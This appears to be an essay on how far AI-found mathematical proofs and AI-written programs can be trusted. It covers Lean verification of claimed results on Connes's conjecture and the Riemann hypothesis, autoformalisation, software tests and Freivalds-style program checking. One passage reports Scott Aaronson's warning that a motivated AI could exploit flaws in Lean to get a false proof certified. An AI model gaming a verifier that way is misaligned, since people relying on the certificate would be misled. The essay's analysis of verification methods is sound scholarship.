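The 40 definitions in the last file include its own versions of a Turing machine and the complexity class NP. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". This suggests that no specialist had checked the statements, though Kallel and El Louadi note that someone may have read them without recording it.

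The result on Connes's conjecture led to a dispute. Alain Connes had proposed that a group is determined by an algebra built from it if the group has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC) and a rigidity property called property (T). A counterexample is a pair of different groups, at least one with both properties, that have the same algebra. Within a day of the release, a critique asserted that OpenAI's groups were not ICC. In September the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the critique's abstract, which describes tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concludes that the conjecture is still open.

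An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. They also pointed out that its text looked machine-written and that the institution it listed seemed to exist only as a website. By late August, according to Kallel and El Louadi, no qualified specialist had publicly read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

Kallel and El Louadi say the disagreement is over whether the lemmas about ICC apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. This is an odd objection to a formal proof, because the kernel would reject a lemma applied to a group that does not meet its conditions. They also report that the file defines ICC in the standard way. The formal groups do not have to match the ones in the paper, since any suitable pair would refute the conjecture. The objection could succeed only if the kernel had failed or another definition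 was wrong.

One definition looks unusual because it tests property (T) only on spaces from the same "universe" as the group. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts its types. For countable groups, this restriction seems harmless, because any violation of property (T) already occurs in a space small enough to have a copy in Lean's lowest universe. Settling the point takes only a few lines, but it requires someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

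The conjecture now has a second refutation. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) constructs a different pair of groups, found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools under Zhou's guidance. Zhou checked the argument, verified parts of it in Lean and published a written proof. Contrary to the critique, the paper describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). It is therefore hard to maintain that the conjecture is still open, but no specialist seems to have published an audit of OpenAI's formal statement yet.

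The non-sofic group result fared better because its statement was short and an expert was interested, neither of which more computing power would have provided. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls hearing from colleagues the day after the result began to circulate and posting an explanation of its main ideas a few days later. The proof relied on Thom's earlier work, and the statement needed only three special definitions.

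### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is 17.4 million lines long.

The statement takes one line. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In Lean it reads, in effect:

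for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, … and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because ζ is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A number theorist can compare this line with a textbook in a minute. The definition of ζ takes longer to check, but it comes from Mathlib and Alpöge did not write it for this proof.

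A joint statement issued the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses full confidence in the proof. It answers four questions:

| Question | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Does the code build? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
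| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out a quietly altered definition. The checker Nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised it. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a serious weakness if Claude had judged the proof, but the checkers did that,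 and other people could repeat every run.

The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much a person has to read. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof, that needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

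Xena considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that this statement is right. The theorem lists every finite simple group. If a faulty definition had left one off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a faulty definition had added an extra group to the list, the theorem would still be true, so a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

### Trusting what nobody has read

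Mathematicians disagree about how far such results count as known. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, bets that the Riemann proof will stand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws, but he sees no sign that this happened here. By then, several AI results had been withdrawn, but none that had a Lean certificate. Aaronson also expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years.

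Benjamin Friedman is more reserved in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls accepting them an appeal to authority, arguing that a mathematician knows a theorem only after studying the argument and failing to find a flaw in it. Hales puts more weight on the reliability that mathematics offers science. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) but warn that doing it hastily could cause lasting damage.

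Friedman's objection applies to much of ordinary mathematics, because people regularly cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. They usually trust that the author and a referee have read them. For the Riemann proof, they can rely on several different checkers having accepted every step. This is stronger evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why. That matters little to someone who needs the hypothesis as a step in another proof, but someone who hoped a proof would explain the primes still doesn't have an explanation.

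### Formalising a question many times

If reading statements is the bottleneck, a model might take over that work too. It could translate a question into Lean twenty times, and a program could then try to prove the versions equivalent. Lean's kernel would check each proof, so two statements that look nothing alike would count as the same if each implied the other. This solves the matching problem that makes ordinary votes unreliable.

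However, translations can be provably equivalent and still misstate the question. If all twenty translations of Fermat's Last Theorem fail to exclude zero, the kernel can certify that they are equivalent even though all of them are wrong. Voting again selects the model's most common output, which in this case is a translation.

Testing for provable equivalence can also match statements that mean different things. As Dawson pointed out, any two proved theorems imply each other, so Fermat's Last Theorem is provably equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A useful test has to allow only short, routine proofs of equivalence, but it will then miss some statements that mean the same thing.

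Published measurements are few and mostly concern older models. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o translate undergraduate-level problems into Lean, and a single translation was right 34.9% of the time. When they generated many translations, discarded those that Lean rejected and chose among the rest by agreement, accuracy rose to 53.2%. Much of the gain probably came from the discarding, since Lean had rejected the initial translation in 86.6% of GPT-4o's errors. Even so, nearly half of the chosen statements were wrong. Current models are surely better, but the result shows that a translation chosen by agreement can still misstate the original problem.

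Disagreement is more informative, because if two versions are not equivalent, at least one of them is unfaithful or the question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on a question by Erdős about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. That project resolved nine formal statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. For their own benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that a model had formalised.

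Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can remove this step, because checking a formal statement against a question mechanically requires a formal version of the question, and someone must then decide whether that version is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues similarly prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like Richardson's theorem on matching expressions, their result concerns procedures that must work in every case, so it leaves open how often a good model gets ordinary statements right.

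Because of this regress, people must validate a model's translations before relying on them, but as with comparing approaches, a person doesn't have to read every statement. In the meantime, a model can make the reading easier by testing a statement on simple cases. For example, trying *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 immediately exposes the error in the faulty version of Fermat's theorem.

### Objects that are easy to check

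Some answers need no formal proof because anyone can check them directly. The Jacobian conjecture was that a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is a constant other than zero. In July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. It is a map that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. Whether or not the model had a good reason for trying that map, a reader can check it by expanding the determinant to see that it is a constant other than zero, then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse.

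Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, not an object. Even where an object would do, someone has to write a program to check it, and that program can be faulty. In July 2026 another benchmark dropped two problems because their checkers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. A benchmark of formulas accepts an answer that matches the true value to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof.

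### Software tests

A test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the right one. Unlike a model's opinion of the program, the result does not depend on what the program's author believed. But a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. A program that counts every fourth year as a leap year would pass a test for every year from 1901 to 2099, but it would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year.

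Random inputs help against common errors. If a program fails on a share *f* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A set of 1,000 tests misses a bug that affects one input in a hundred only about once in 23,000 tries, but it misses a bug that affects one in a million 99.9% of the time. Nobody knows in advance what fraction *f* of inputs a bug affects, and rare inputs are often the ones that matter, such as those an attacker uses to trigger a security flaw. This is one reason so many wrong programs passed the public tests in Xu and colleagues' study.

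When a model writes both the program and the tests, the same misreading can affect both. If the model treats every fourth year as a leap year, its test for 2100 will expect the wrong answer. A correctness proof covers the inputs that tests miss, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, and Kallel and El Louadi note that a specification may fail to capture the security property its users care about.

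### Freivalds's test and program checking

For some problems, a handful of cheap random tests is almost conclusive, whoever supplied the answer. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a test for matrix multiplication. Suppose an untrusted program returns *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a list *r* of *n* zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin for each entry.
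2. Compute *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*.
3. Reject *C* if *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ.

Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) but *Cr* is (41, 94), so the checker rejects the answer. With *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. The test catches this error whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time.

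No wrong answer can do better than that. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some entry *D*ᵢⱼ that is not zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *D*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ plus terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ can make the total zero. A wrong *C* therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and it passes *k* separate tests with probability at most

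1/2ᵏ.

Twenty tests reduce this to less than one in a million. Multiplying matrices with 1,000 rows the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while twenty tests take at most 60 million.

Repeating a model's check of a proof does not give the same guarantee as repeating Freivalds's test, because Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong answer separately. A model that misses one wrong proof in ten on average may miss a particular one every time, as happened with the olympiad proof that passed all 24 checks. In Freivalds's test, the structure of multiplication prevents this, because a single wrong entry affects half of all possible tests. The checker also tosses the coins after the answer is fixed, so a program cannot prepare an error that will pass.

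Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the general idea in 1989 under the name program checking. Their checker examines a program's answer to one input. It should accept if the program is correct on all inputs, and it should very probably reject if the answer to this input is wrong. The checker may run the program again, but it must do less work than solving the problem from scratch.

One of their examples comes close to self-verification that works. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose a program states that networks *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to *G*. A correct program answers yes if the checker picked *G* and no if it picked *H*. But if *G* and *H* are isomorphic, the program can't tell which one was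 picked, so it gives the wrong answer half the time, and twenty rounds will almost certainly reveal the error. If the program instead states that the networks are isomorphic, the checker asks further questions to obtain a relabelling, then checks it line by line.

The untrusted program can help to check itself here because the checker knows in advance how the right answers to the different questions must be related. Khanbayov and Kurban used a weaker relation for their redrawn charts, that the right answers are all the same. A model can satisfy that relation by misreading every drawing in the same way.

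### Where no such check exists

Most questions people ask a model lack this structure. In the experimental sciences, a measurement can take the judge's place. If a model predicts the melting point of a new compound, a chemist can make the compound and heat it, though this may take months and the result has a margin of error. Events also show whether a forecast was right, but only after the decision that depended on it. In medicine, patients' outcomes can show how well a model's advice works on average, but they seldom show whether a different treatment would have been better for one patient.

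A new legal case may have no confirmed answer until a court rules, and most disputes never reach a court. A company can formalise its tax rules and prove that its software follows them, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the formal rules match the meaning of the legislation. People can't check a historical explanation, or a judgement about whether a policy is fair, by repeating a calculation or waiting for a result. They can check the facts it relies on, but then they have to weigh the reasons themselves.
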